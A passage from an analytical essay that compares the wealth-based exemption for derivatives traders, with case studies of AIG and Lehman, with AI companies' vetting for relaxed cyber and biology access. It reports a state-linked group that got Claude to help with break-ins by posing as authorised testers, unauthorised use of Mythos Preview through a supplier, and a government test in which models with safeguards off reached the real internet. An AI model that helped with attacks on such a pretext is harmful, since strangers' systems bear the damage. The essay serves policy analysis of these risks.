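Rising incomes may explain some of the buying, because the managers' average income at purchase rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom. But analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers sold many of their boom-time homes during the bust, which suggests they had expected their higher incomes to last. Cheng and colleagues point out that they could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. The managers were not subprime borrowers, and their own purchases are little evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Perhaps nobody could have spotted the bubble from the information available.

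Even so, this raises doubts about any exemption that relies on expertise. The managers understood mortgage securities far better than the lawyers did, but they had no visible advantage in foreseeing a fall in the whole market. An expert can be very good at comparing mortgage securities and still share the common belief that house prices won't fall nationwide. Few of the managers can have had the $10 million needed to qualify as individuals, though their employers qualified easily.

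### Why a crude threshold may still be best

One defense of the asset test is that it gives dealers legal certainty, even if rich firms aren't wise. A dealer about to sign a swap needs to know whether the contract will hold up in three years, when one side will have lost money, and can find out from the customer's balance sheet. A test of whether the customer understood the contract would bring back the old legal uncertainty, because only a trial could settle it. This uncertainty matters because the dealer has usually hedged the swap with a second one, on which it still has to pay if a court voids the first.

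This kind of doubt had recently cost banks in Britain hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1991 the country's highest court ruled that local councils had no legal power to enter into swaps, which made the banks' contracts with dozens of councils void.

A threshold is also easy to administer, because most of the arguing happens when it is set. When Congress told the CFTC and the SEC to further define this term and several others after the crisis, the agencies received about 968 written comments and attended about 114 meetings before issuing their joint rule, according to the Federal Register (2012). Thousands of firms could then apply the rule without asking permission. Testing a company's knowledge would also be awkward in practice, since the employee who passed the exam might soon leave.

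Dealers' need for certainty is a good reason to use a test that the parties can complete before they sign, but a weaker reason to base that test on wealth. A public register of firms that employ a qualified derivatives specialist would give a dealer as much certainty as a balance sheet does, at some extra cost, though neither test protects people outside the contract.

### What AI companies ask applicants to prove

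The AI programmes for security work require much more. Under Anthropic's current terms, individuals must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work.

Defense Access is the lowest tier, and it includes Mythos. Its test covers who applicants are and what they say they do. Beyond that, applicants only have to attest to some basic account security and accept the terms. They don't have to show a qualification or a past project.

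Red Team Access requires different evidence of competence from different applicants. An established testing firm needs one item, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such an item must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, show public information about its services, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security programme and its members' skill. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

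OpenAI lists broader factors, including identity, risk, intended use and what the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity generally. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| What the test covers | Eligible contract participant | AI programmes for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Left to the two parties | Seller checks documents |
| Wealth | Main criterion for most companies and individuals | Not a stated criterion |
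| Skill | Not tested | Tested in Anthropic's higher tiers |
| Permission for the particular job | Not part of the definition | Applicant promises to have it |
| Account security | Not part of the definition | Applicant attests, and the seller's software enforces some of it |
| Later misconduct | Doesn't end eligibility | Seller can withdraw access |
| Author of the criteria | Congress | Seller |
| Judge of a doubtful case | A court | Seller |

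Of the programmes' requirements, permission for the job matters most to outsiders, but it is among those the programmes verify least. An in-house red team confirms that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, but Anthropic can't review every approval. Some of the account rules are firmer. Anthropic's developer console doesn't switch on the relaxed access until the login keys meet the tier's requirements, and every administrator takes a seat whether or not they do security work. But background checks on staff depend on the applicant's word.

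### The seller as examiner

An AI company writes the criteria for exemption, decides who meets them and sells the product. A swap dealer also profits from finding its customer eligible, but Congress wrote the definition, and a court could overrule a dealer who misapplied it.

An AI developer is hurt more by refusing an honest customer than by admitting a dishonest one. If it refuses an honest bank, it loses a sale and the bank complains. The victims of a dishonest firm are mostly strangers to the developer, and they may never learn which model the attacker used. Anthropic retreated on data retention after what PYMNTS called customer pushback, which shows that large buyers can change a safety term, though that term didn't concern which customers to admit.

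I would not push this too far for individual applicants, whose subscriptions bring in little compared with the damage one scandal could do.

The concern is greater for big contracts. OpenAI says that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to its specialised cyber model. That is the right rule, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI treats a valuable customer with a borderline application.

### Stolen logins, false identities and a side door

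Even a perfect examiner can't screen out someone who steals an approved customer's login, because the thief never applies. Phishing-resistant login methods make such theft harder, and a key that expires after seven days limits how long a thief can use it.

Limits on user numbers help because each additional user is another person who could lose control of their login. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. In a team of 25, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. It rises to 53% in a team of 75 and is close to 100% in a company with 1,000 users.

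Impersonation happens earlier, when somebody pretends to be a legitimate professional. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had got Claude to help with a series of break-ins, partly by claiming to work for a security firm doing authorised tests. A programme that checks documents is harder to fool than a model, but document checks and interviews can fail too. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and passed a background check and four video interviews.

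The best-known failure of restricted access involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that access with information from an earlier breach at another company to work out where the model was. No one has reported a stolen customer login or a false application. Bloomberg reported that the group had kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks.

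Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The details of the method come from Bloomberg. "Leaked" is a little strong, since the group reportedly used the model without copying it.

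David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 or so companies Anthropic had chosen probably had access. He is right about the general risk, but the leak reportedly came through Anthropic's own supplier, and stricter vetting of those companies would not have prevented it. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had the model. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a state has more resources than a chat group.

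A party that lies about its assets to enter a derivatives contract is most likely to harm the counterparty that failed to check, whereas an impostor in an AI programme gets a tool that can be used against anyone's computer.

### How many hostile accounts get through

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity and use checks will not prevent all misuse. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what that could mean. If *N* accounts apply, a share *h* of them are hostile, and screening catches a share *c* of the hostile ones, then the number of hostile accounts admitted is:

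*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

With 10,000 applications, 1% of them hostile and 95% of those caught, 100 hostile accounts apply and 5 get in.

| Applications | Hostile applications (1%) | Admitted if screening catches 95% | Admitted if screening catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

A programme that grows tenfold has to cut its miss rate to a tenth, from 5% to 0.5%, to keep the number of hostile accounts the same. The share of applicants who are hostile may well rise too, because a more capable model is worth more effort to an attacker.

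Repeat applications let in more hostile applicants. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, which is fair to an honest researcher who sent the wrong certificate. If each of the 100 hostile applicants tried ten times, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance, about 40 would get in. Real attempts aren't independent. The company can remember a suspicious applicant, which lowers the odds of later attempts, but the applicant can also learn from each refusal, which raises them.

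Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than hostile applicants who pass screening. Suppose the programme wrongly refuses 2% of its 9,900 honest applicants and admits the other 9,702. If thieves take over 0.5% of those accounts in a year, they will control about 49, roughly ten times the 5 hostile applicants who got past the examiner. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would then remove 4 hostile accounts, while halving the rate of theft would remove about 24. The ratio depends entirely on these invented figures. Still, a company whose entrance checks are already fairly good should probably spend its next dollar on login security and on monitoring admitted accounts.

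The programme could still be worthwhile, because in the same example it also gives the tool to more than 9,000 defenders. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm from 54 hostile accounts depends on how much damage each of those accounts can do before someone notices.

### Who gets the best tools

Refusing people access also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest models. By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had just expanded the group of approved users to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios also noted that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

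OpenAI anticipated this objection in April, when it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. One of its review factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, is hard to reconcile with that promise. Unlike an identity document, a contribution to the ecosystem is a matter of opinion, and a large security company will find it easier to demonstrate than the only technician at a rural hospital.

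A company that can review only a few applicants properly still has good reason to start with the large organisations whose software the most people use. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and everyone who installs the update benefits without having to apply for anything.

The argument is weaker for security vendors, who compete with one another. A vendor with early access can offer a service that its rivals can't match, even if its engineers are no better. OpenAI also sells its own security product, Codex Security, so some of the firms asking it for access are its competitors. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has refused any firm for that reason, but a refused firm could not easily find out whether it had.

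Anthropic's published criteria and two-day target for Defense Access have since made lobbying less necessary for ordinary defensive work. For the higher tiers, a refused applicant can send better evidence, but the same company decides again. In the swap market, a firm with $10 million in assets was eligible whatever any particular bank thought of it, and if one dealer turned it down, it could try another.

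## How losses from exempt derivatives reached outsiders

A firm buying credit protection in 2005 could check the seller's capital before signing, but it usually couldn't find out how much protection the seller had sold to others. Derivatives law did not require the seller to tell anyone.

### One seller and many buyers

Suppose a seller has capital *K* and has promised to pay *L* to each of *n* buyers if one event occurs, such as the default of a particular bond. If the seller has enough money, each buyer gets *L*. If it doesn't, and the buyers share its capital equally, each gets *K*/*n*. A buyer therefore recovers the smaller of the two:

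recovery = min(*L*, *K* ÷ *n*)

Say the seller has $100 million and sells contracts of $10 million each, all on the same bond, for an annual fee of 1%.

| Contracts sold | Total promised | Each buyer recovers | Seller's fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $200 million | $5 million | $2 million |
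| 50 | $500 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The seller in the last row has ten times the money needed to pay any one of its fifty buyers. But if the bond defaults, it owes all fifty at once, and each gets a fifth of what it was promised.

The seller has a reason to keep selling contracts because it can't lose more than $100 million. Each contract after the tenth brings in another $100,000 a year and adds nothing to the seller's possible loss. With an eleventh contract, the amount each buyer can recover drops from $10 million to about $9.09 million, and the eleventh buyer's share comes entirely out of what the first ten would have received. The first ten buyers chose to rely on this seller, but none of them agreed to the eleventh contract.

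Ordinary insurers also promise far more than they could pay at once, which is usually safe because houses in different towns rarely burn down at the same time. Stulz (2009) explains in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* that credit protection is different because companies tend to default together in recessions. A seller can't eliminate that risk by writing more contracts.

So far only the buyers have lost money, and all of them may be sophisticated. But suppose one buyer is a bank that relied on the protection when it borrowed $9 million to buy the $10 million bond. If the bond becomes worthless, the bank receives $2 million and still owes $9 million to lenders who may never have heard of the seller.

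### Acharya and Bisin's model

Acharya and Bisin (2014) modelled this problem in *Counterparty risk externality*. In their main example, there is a 10% chance of a bad year, in which some people will earn nothing and others will have 10 units of income. The first group buys insurance from the second. Each contract promises 1 unit, so the sellers can honour ten contracts. If they sell a larger number *z*, the buyers share the 10 units and each contract pays 10/*z*. Sellers who default also suffer a bankruptcy cost on every contract.

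With the example's numbers, buyers will pay 0.325 for each unit they really expect to receive in a bad year. Of this, 0.1 reflects the chance of a bad year. The other 0.225 is a risk premium, which exists because a bad year hurts the economy as a whole and nobody can diversify it away. If buyers can see *z*, the sellers' total revenue beyond ten contracts is:

price × quantity = (0.325 × 10/*z*) × *z* = 3.25

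Sellers earn the same revenue however many contracts they sell, and an eleventh would expose them to bankruptcy costs, so they stop at ten.

If buyers can't see *z*, they can't make the price depend on it. Each seller then takes the price as given and treats every extra contract as extra income. When bankruptcy costs 0.5 per contract, the sellers issue about 11 contracts, and each contract pays 0.91. When bankruptcy costs only 0.01 per contract, they issue about 548, and each contract pays about 0.02.

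Buyers in the model expect the defaults and pay less for the contracts, and in this example they end up no worse off. They also buy more contracts to make up for the low payout, which lowers the payout on each contract further. The waste is the bankruptcy costs, which the sellers bear. The model therefore shows that rational professionals can sell too much protection, which is a problem for an exemption based on sophistication. But the model includes no outsiders. Acharya and Bisin mention damage to other firms only as a further possibility, and that would probably require buyers to have overestimated their protection or to have debts of their own.

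Disclosure works in the model by changing the price a seller faces. In the general version, buyers have to know more than the seller's own total position, because a seller that has hedged with a weak firm is itself weak. A clearing system that records all trades and publishes everyone's positions can supply this information. A registry that only regulators can read is not enough, since it leaves the price unchanged. Collateral helps, but the two parties to a contract set it without accounting for everything else the seller has sold. The collateral needed to deter default may also be more than the seller can afford if the seller loses little by defaulting.

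In *Nirvana Is Just a Band*, Pirrong (2009) was sceptical of an earlier version of this argument by Acharya and other colleagues. Acharya and Bisin acknowledge that, because firms trade all day, buyers might need to see a seller's positions continuously, or even before a trade, which participants in some markets would find intrusive.

### AIG's swaps and the demands for collateral

AIG was an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets. By the end of 2007 it had sold credit default swaps with a notional amount of $527 billion, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). Most of these swaps did little damage. European banks had bought most of the swaps in a $379 billion portfolio to reduce the capital their regulators required, and AIG's reported loss on that portfolio in 2008 was about 0.1%.

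AIG's trouble came from $78 billion of swaps on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of debt, in this case largely mortgages. Junior investors in a CDO take the first losses, which makes the senior part look very safe. AIG's swaps insured the senior part. AIG did not hedge them as a dealer would have, so it would lose money if house prices fell, and the most it could earn was its fee.

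AIG generally posted no collateral at the start, and its later obligations varied by bank. Goldman Sachs could demand collateral once the insured securities had lost more than 4% of their value, and Société Générale once they had lost 8%, as long as AIG kept a high credit rating. RBS could demand it for any loss, and some contracts did not provide for collateral at all. Many of the thresholds fell if AIG's rating fell, so a downgrade would bring demands from many banks at once, just when AIG would find it hardest to borrow.

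| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On Monday 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Total demands were $8.6 billion higher than on the Friday before, and Société Générale's had more than doubled.

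The recovery formula does not fit AIG perfectly, because when a seller has promised collateral, *K* should be the cash it can raise by the deadline rather than its total equity. AIG's equity at the end of 2007 was about $96 billion, more than the whole notional amount of its CDO swaps. But much of that equity was in regulated insurance subsidiaries, which need capital to protect their policyholders, and AIG could not turn it into cash over a weekend.

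AIG was also losing money in a business unrelated to swaps. Its life insurers lent bonds in exchange for cash, which AIG invested heavily in mortgage-related securities. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back at short notice. On 15 September 2008 alone, AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. It lost about $21 billion on this lending that year, compared with $28.6 billion on its swaps.

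### The rescue and the banks

The Federal Reserve agreed to rescue AIG on 16 September, and the assistance that the government made available eventually reached $182.3 billion.

AIG's swap buyers received $22.4 billion in collateral before the rescue and another $17.7 billion after it. In November and December, Maiden Lane III, a company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, bought the insured CDOs from the banks for $26.8 billion. In return, the banks agreed to terminate the swaps. GAO, the congressional auditor, identifies those swaps as a significant source of AIG's cash problems. Together with the collateral the banks already held on the CDOs, the payment came to roughly $62 billion, about the full face value.

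McDonald and Paulson argue convincingly that the banks benefited by less than the full $62 billion that some press reports counted. Even if AIG had gone bankrupt, the banks would have kept the collateral they already had, and Maiden Lane III paid an estimated market price. The clearest benefit is the $17.7 billion that AIG could pay only because of the rescue. The government's purchases also did better than many people expected, with Maiden Lane III and a similar company for the securities-lending assets making a combined gain of $9.5 billion. But taxpayers had carried a risk that no private buyer would take on those terms in September 2008.

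What would have happened without a rescue is harder to say. McDonald and Paulson looked at the six banks with the largest shortfalls:

| Bank | Collateral AIG had not posted | Share of the bank's equity | Asset sales needed to restore its ratio of equity to assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $4.2 billion | 7.6% | $128 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $2.5 billion | 5.4% | $59 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $1.0 billion | 2.7% | $24 billion |
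| UBS | $1.0 billion | 2.4% | $43 billion |
| DZ Bank | $0.7 billion | 7.0% | $47 billion |
| Rabobank | $0.6 billion | 1.3% | $12 billion |

None of these losses alone would have wiped out a bank, but the last column is more worrying. A bank that loses 7.6% of its equity has to sell 7.6% of its assets to restore its ratio of equity to assets. For the six banks together, that means selling $312 billion of assets in a market that was already falling. Those sales would have lowered prices for everyone who held similar assets, including firms that had never dealt with AIG. The figure is rough, because banks could instead raise new capital, accept a lower ratio, or cut lending to companies and households.

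Goldman told reporters that its losses would have been negligible, because it held collateral and had bought protection against AIG's failure. That may well be true of Goldman, although that week it would have relied on other sellers of protection to pay.

Stulz suspects that a default on AIG's ordinary debts would have done more harm than a default on its swaps. AIG had $20 billion outstanding in commercial paper, short-term company debt that money market funds often hold, and investors were already fleeing those funds. AIG's life insurance customers were exposed too. Eight of its eleven largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital without the money that the rescue made possible. These customers were not sophisticated derivatives traders, but most of the danger to them came from securities lending rather than derivatives.

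### Lehman's derivatives

People feared that Lehman's default would hurt the firms that had sold protection against it. Lehman was also a large derivatives dealer, and they feared that all its clients would lose their counterparty.

Losses on protection against Lehman's default were smaller than many people feared. Stulz reports estimates of up to $400 billion for the notional amount of that protection. The main registry had contracts for $72 billion, on which sellers owed a little over 91 cents on the dollar. Because many firms had both bought and sold protection, only $5.2 billion changed hands through the registry after offsetting. The total for unregistered contracts is unknown, but the settlement went smoothly. However, nobody could be sure of this in advance, and a bank that doesn't know which other banks are about to lose money may stop lending to all of them.

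A dealer's failure can do damage even if its contracts offset one another exactly, because its clients all have to replace their contracts at the same time, when other dealers are reluctant to trade. Some clients may also struggle to recover collateral they had posted if the dealer pledged it again for its own borrowing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, found that a month before Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still looking for information on the exposures created by Lehman's derivatives. The New York Fed lacked this information because the market was exempt from reporting.

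However, derivatives did not bring Lehman down. Its real estate holdings were worth more than four times its equity, and it depended on short-term borrowing. Its default on about $5.7 billion of commercial paper also hurt money market funds, so its losses could reach ordinary savers even without swaps.

### How fast the market grew

The notional amount of all OTC derivatives was about $80 trillion at the end of 1998. Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, uses data from the Bank for International Settlements and the Commission to give totals of $88 trillion at the end of 1999, $95 trillion in 2000 and $672 trillion in 2008. Credit default swaps grew much faster. Stulz gives an estimate of $180 billion for 1998 and official figures of $6 trillion for 2004 and $57 trillion for June 2008.

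Notional amounts overstate the risk for the reasons given earlier, and they overstate it further when dealers pass their risk on to one another. Stulz imagines a hedge fund that buys $10 million of protection from a dealer. The dealer buys the same protection from a second dealer, which buys it from a third, which buys it from another hedge fund that wants the risk. The four contracts add $40 million to the notional total, although only $10 million of risk has passed from one fund to the other. Notional amounts can also fall while risk rises. During 2008 the notional amount of credit default swaps fell, while their market value rose from $2 trillion to $5.6 trillion because defaults had become more likely.

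The market value of all OTC derivatives still rose more than sixfold, from $3.2 trillion in 2000 to $20.3 trillion in 2008. Each new dealer in a chain is also another firm that can fail to pay, even when the chain adds no new bet.

### The dispute over the 2000 Act

Lynn Stout, a law professor, blamed the crisis mainly on the 2000 Act. Stout argues that for centuries, English and American courts refused to enforce a derivative unless at least one party was using it to hedge. Speculators therefore traded on exchanges, which used methods such as membership rules and margin to make traders pay what they owed. The Commodity Exchange Act later kept speculation on exchanges by banning most futures trading elsewhere. Exemptions weakened these limits in the 1990s, and in 2000 Congress made purely speculative private contracts enforceable. The market then grew enormously, and several large firms collapsed.

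The Commission's majority made a more limited claim in 2011. It called the Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis" and said derivatives contributed to the crisis in three ways. Credit default swaps made mortgage securities easier to sell, because investors could insure them. They also made synthetic CDOs possible, which are bets on mortgage securities that the CDO doesn't own. Finally, AIG's near-failure and the unseen contracts between large banks spread panic. But the majority also blamed weak mortgage lending, excessive borrowing, credit rating agencies, and regulators who did not use the powers they had.

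The Commission's Republican members disagreed. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quotes one of their two dissents: "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis". Peter Wallison, who wrote the other, mainly blamed government policies to expand home ownership. According to ThinkAdvisor (2011), he argued that the Commission had found no evidence that swaps contributed significantly to the crisis through links between firms, and that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps.

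Stulz likewise concludes that these swaps did not cause the main events of the crisis, and notes that the market for them worked well for much of the crisis's first year. In a reply to Stout (2009), in *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them*, the finance professor Jean Helwege similarly argued that Washington Mutual, Countrywide, Bear Stearns and Lehman would have lost money even if AIG had sold no swaps, because their losses came from making or holding mortgages and securities based on them.

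This is strong evidence against Stout's ranking of the causes, and some of Stout's examples are weak. Bear Stearns fell mainly because of its exposure to subprime mortgages. Pirrong, who also replied to the 2009 article, observes that Enron made money from trading derivatives and lost it on other investments. Pirrong also argues that the old rule would not have prevented AIG's deals, because most of the buyers were banks hedging securities they held. Stout answered that neither AIG nor Goldman owned the bonds in question. But Maiden Lane III bought about $62 billion of the insured securities from AIG's counterparties, which suggests that Pirrong was right about most of them.

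It is less clear whether the swaps created risk or only moved it. Pirrong argues that without AIG, the banks would have borne the mortgage losses themselves, and the government would have had to rescue them directly. AIG's shareholders at least absorbed some of the losses first. This argument is persuasive for mortgage securities that would have existed anyway. But Pirrong concedes that AIG's insurance led to some increase in the number of securities issued and held by banks, and nobody in this debate offers a good estimate of its size.

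Synthetic CDOs did create new bets. Stulz explains that investors wanted more exposure to subprime mortgages than the existing mortgages could provide, so they got it through swaps. Every loss on such a bet is somebody else's gain, as he notes, but the bets can still do harm. If a heavily indebted bank loses $1 billion to a hedge fund, the bank may fail, and the hedge fund won't use its winnings to save it.

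The Act's defenders can also point out that swaps were largely exempt before 2000. Stout acknowledges that most OTC derivatives were already exempt at the end of 1999, and cites a 1994 estimate by congressional auditors that put the market at $12.1 trillion. If that is roughly right, the market grew about sevenfold in the five years or so before the Act and about sevenfold again in the eight years after it. The comparison is rough because the early estimate may not cover exactly the same contracts, but it gives little support to the idea that the Act set off the growth of the market as a whole. It fits better with Stout's wider complaint about deregulation, which includes the 1993 exemption.

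The Act probably mattered more for credit default swaps, the kind AIG sold, because the CFTC could not remove the legal doubt about them by itself. But some trading in them had begun in the 1990s despite that doubt. Britain had made speculative derivatives enforceable in 1986, and AIG's swaps unit did much of its business from London, so without the Act it might have written many of the same contracts under English law.

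Neither side can show what regulators would have done if Congress had not passed the Act. The 1993 exemption didn't require margin or reporting, so keeping it unchanged would not have stopped AIG. The CFTC would have had to add conditions. It was considering this under Born, but her successor supported the exclusion instead. The Act's clearest effect was to take away the CFTC's chance to change its mind as the market grew. On this evidence, the Commission's claim that derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis is much easier to defend than Stout's claim that the Act was the main cause.

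### Whether disclosure or margin would have stopped AIG

To judge the danger from AIG's credit default swaps, a bank would have needed to know more than their total. It would have needed to know what AIG had insured and how much collateral other banks could demand after a downgrade. AIG's annual report for 2006 disclosed that it had written $483.6 billion of these swaps, but gave no details. McDonald and Paulson searched the report for "multi-sector", the term for the CDOs that later caused the losses, and did not find it. AIG first told the public about its swaps on these CDOs in August 2007, when the mortgage market was already in trouble.

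Earlier disclosure of those details might have led some banks to charge more for relying on AIG, or to buy protection elsewhere. But it would not have corrected the belief of AIG, the rating agencies and many of the buyers that the insured securities were safe. The head of AIG's swaps unit called these securities "money good", meaning that they would pay in full. By October 2014, 59% of those in Maiden Lane III had been written down. Some banks also had a reason not to examine AIG too closely. Its protection let them hold less capital, so even a doubtful promise could be worth the fee as long as their regulator accepted it.

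Margin would have had a more direct effect, especially if AIG had been required to post some at the start. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AIG earned a fee of 0.1% a year on the $78 billion, or $78 million. Posting 5% in advance would have required $3.9 billion of collateral. If funding that collateral cost two percentage points a year more than AIG earned on it, the cost would be $78 million a year, equal to the whole fee. AIG might then have charged much more or sold far fewer swaps.

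A requirement to post full collateral for every later fall in value would have forced AIG to cover its losses as they occurred. It might have had to stop or raise capital in 2007, while investors were still willing to supply it, and one downgrade could not have triggered so many new demands for collateral. Clearing would probably have been impractical for these swaps, because the insured CDOs hardly traded and AIG argued with its counterparties for months about what they were worth. Those disputes would also have made daily margin difficult to set.

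Margin can also hurt a swap seller's other creditors. Swap counterparties can keep the collateral they hold if the seller goes bankrupt, while most other creditors have to wait and share what is left. Every dollar AIG posted to Goldman therefore left a dollar less for others. Collateral demanded late is particularly dangerous because it drains a firm's cash when the firm is already weak. AIG had to post collateral even if a security's price had fallen further than the likely defaults justified.

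Insurance law might also have restrained AIG. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Commission concluded that regulating the swaps as insurance would have required AIG to hold adequate capital and prevented it from promising collateral or selling protection to speculators. These restrictions would probably have made the swaps business much safer. But AIG's life insurers, which were already regulated as insurance companies, still lost about $21 billion by lending out their bonds.

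## How harm from an exempt AI user reaches outsiders

AIG was the first to lose money on its swaps, and the danger to everyone else came through the firms it owed. An AI user, by contrast, can injure a stranger directly and lose nothing. Relaxed safeguards make such injuries more likely because they give malicious users better help and let a model working for an honest user do something the user never intended.

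### Whether experts or novices gain more dangerous help

Exempting experts would be fairly safe if they already knew everything dangerous that a model could tell them. Most researchers, however, have studied novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggest that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from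 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

Work at a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models answered biology problems 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

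The two results are consistent if a model supplies knowledge but not practical skill. That may be less reassuring now, because both teams tested models much weaker than today's. Neither study shows what an expert would have gained.

An older experiment, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), did compare the two groups. It gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model improved the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and only the biologists had a version of the model that did not refuse risky questions, which could explain some of the difference. Still, experts would plausibly gain more, since they know what to ask and can discard a bad answer.

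Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking most biology requests on Fable 5 in June. It was worried about well-resourced groups doing highly risky research, not only about amateurs. In one test, its models did better than specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Such predictions are mainly useful to people who can make the virus and test them.

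In cybersecurity, the model can do much more of the work itself. For *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues had 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempt a simulated attack, first without a language model and then with one. The novices got about a fifth further with the model and the experts did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that some of its engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. There was no control group, and the engineers were professional programmers rather than true novices, but the anecdote suggests that users may now have to contribute very little.

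In February 2026 Amazon's security staff described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker mostly failed against better-defended systems and moved on to easier ones, so AI seems to have helped more with attacking many systems than with breaching well-defended ones.

The comparison between novices and experts also depends on how the gain is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice who wants to build a weapon has a 0.1% chance of succeeding alone and 0.4% with a model, while an expert's chance rises from 10% to 20%. The model quadruples the novice's chance and only doubles the expert's, but it adds 0.3 percentage points for the novice and 10 for the expert. By that second measure, one malicious expert gains as much as about 33 malicious novices. An access programme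 admits far fewer people than a public release and checks them, which may more than offset the larger gain per expert. But the checks have to be good at detecting bad intentions, because wrongly admitting a skilled applicant can do more harm.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Only one of the dead, a photo editor in Florida, worked for an organisation that the sender had apparently targeted. Two others were postal workers. The remaining two were a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who may have come into contact with contaminated mail.

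The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

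If the FBI was right about Ivins, a person with legitimate work, long experience and an employer's trust can still be dangerous. Thousands of scientists have handled dangerous pathogens without attacking anyone, and one attack in several decades is far too little evidence to estimate how often such people turn out to be dangerous. The case also isn't direct evidence about AI, which Ivins did not have and would hardly have needed.

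In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but hurt nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. An attacker needs the intention, the skill and the right material, and few people have all three. A programme that gives biologists a less restricted model selects people who already have the skill and often the laboratory, which leaves their intentions as the main protection for everyone else. This is a good reason for the life-science programmes to examine the institution's biosafety controls as well as the applicant, so that a colleague or a locked freezer might stop someone the AI company has misjudged.

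### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Nobody involved wanted to harm anyone. AISI is a government body whose staff test frontier models for a living, and AI companies trust it enough to switch off safeguards for it. The developers' cyber classifiers were off during the exercise, and the models had access to the real internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

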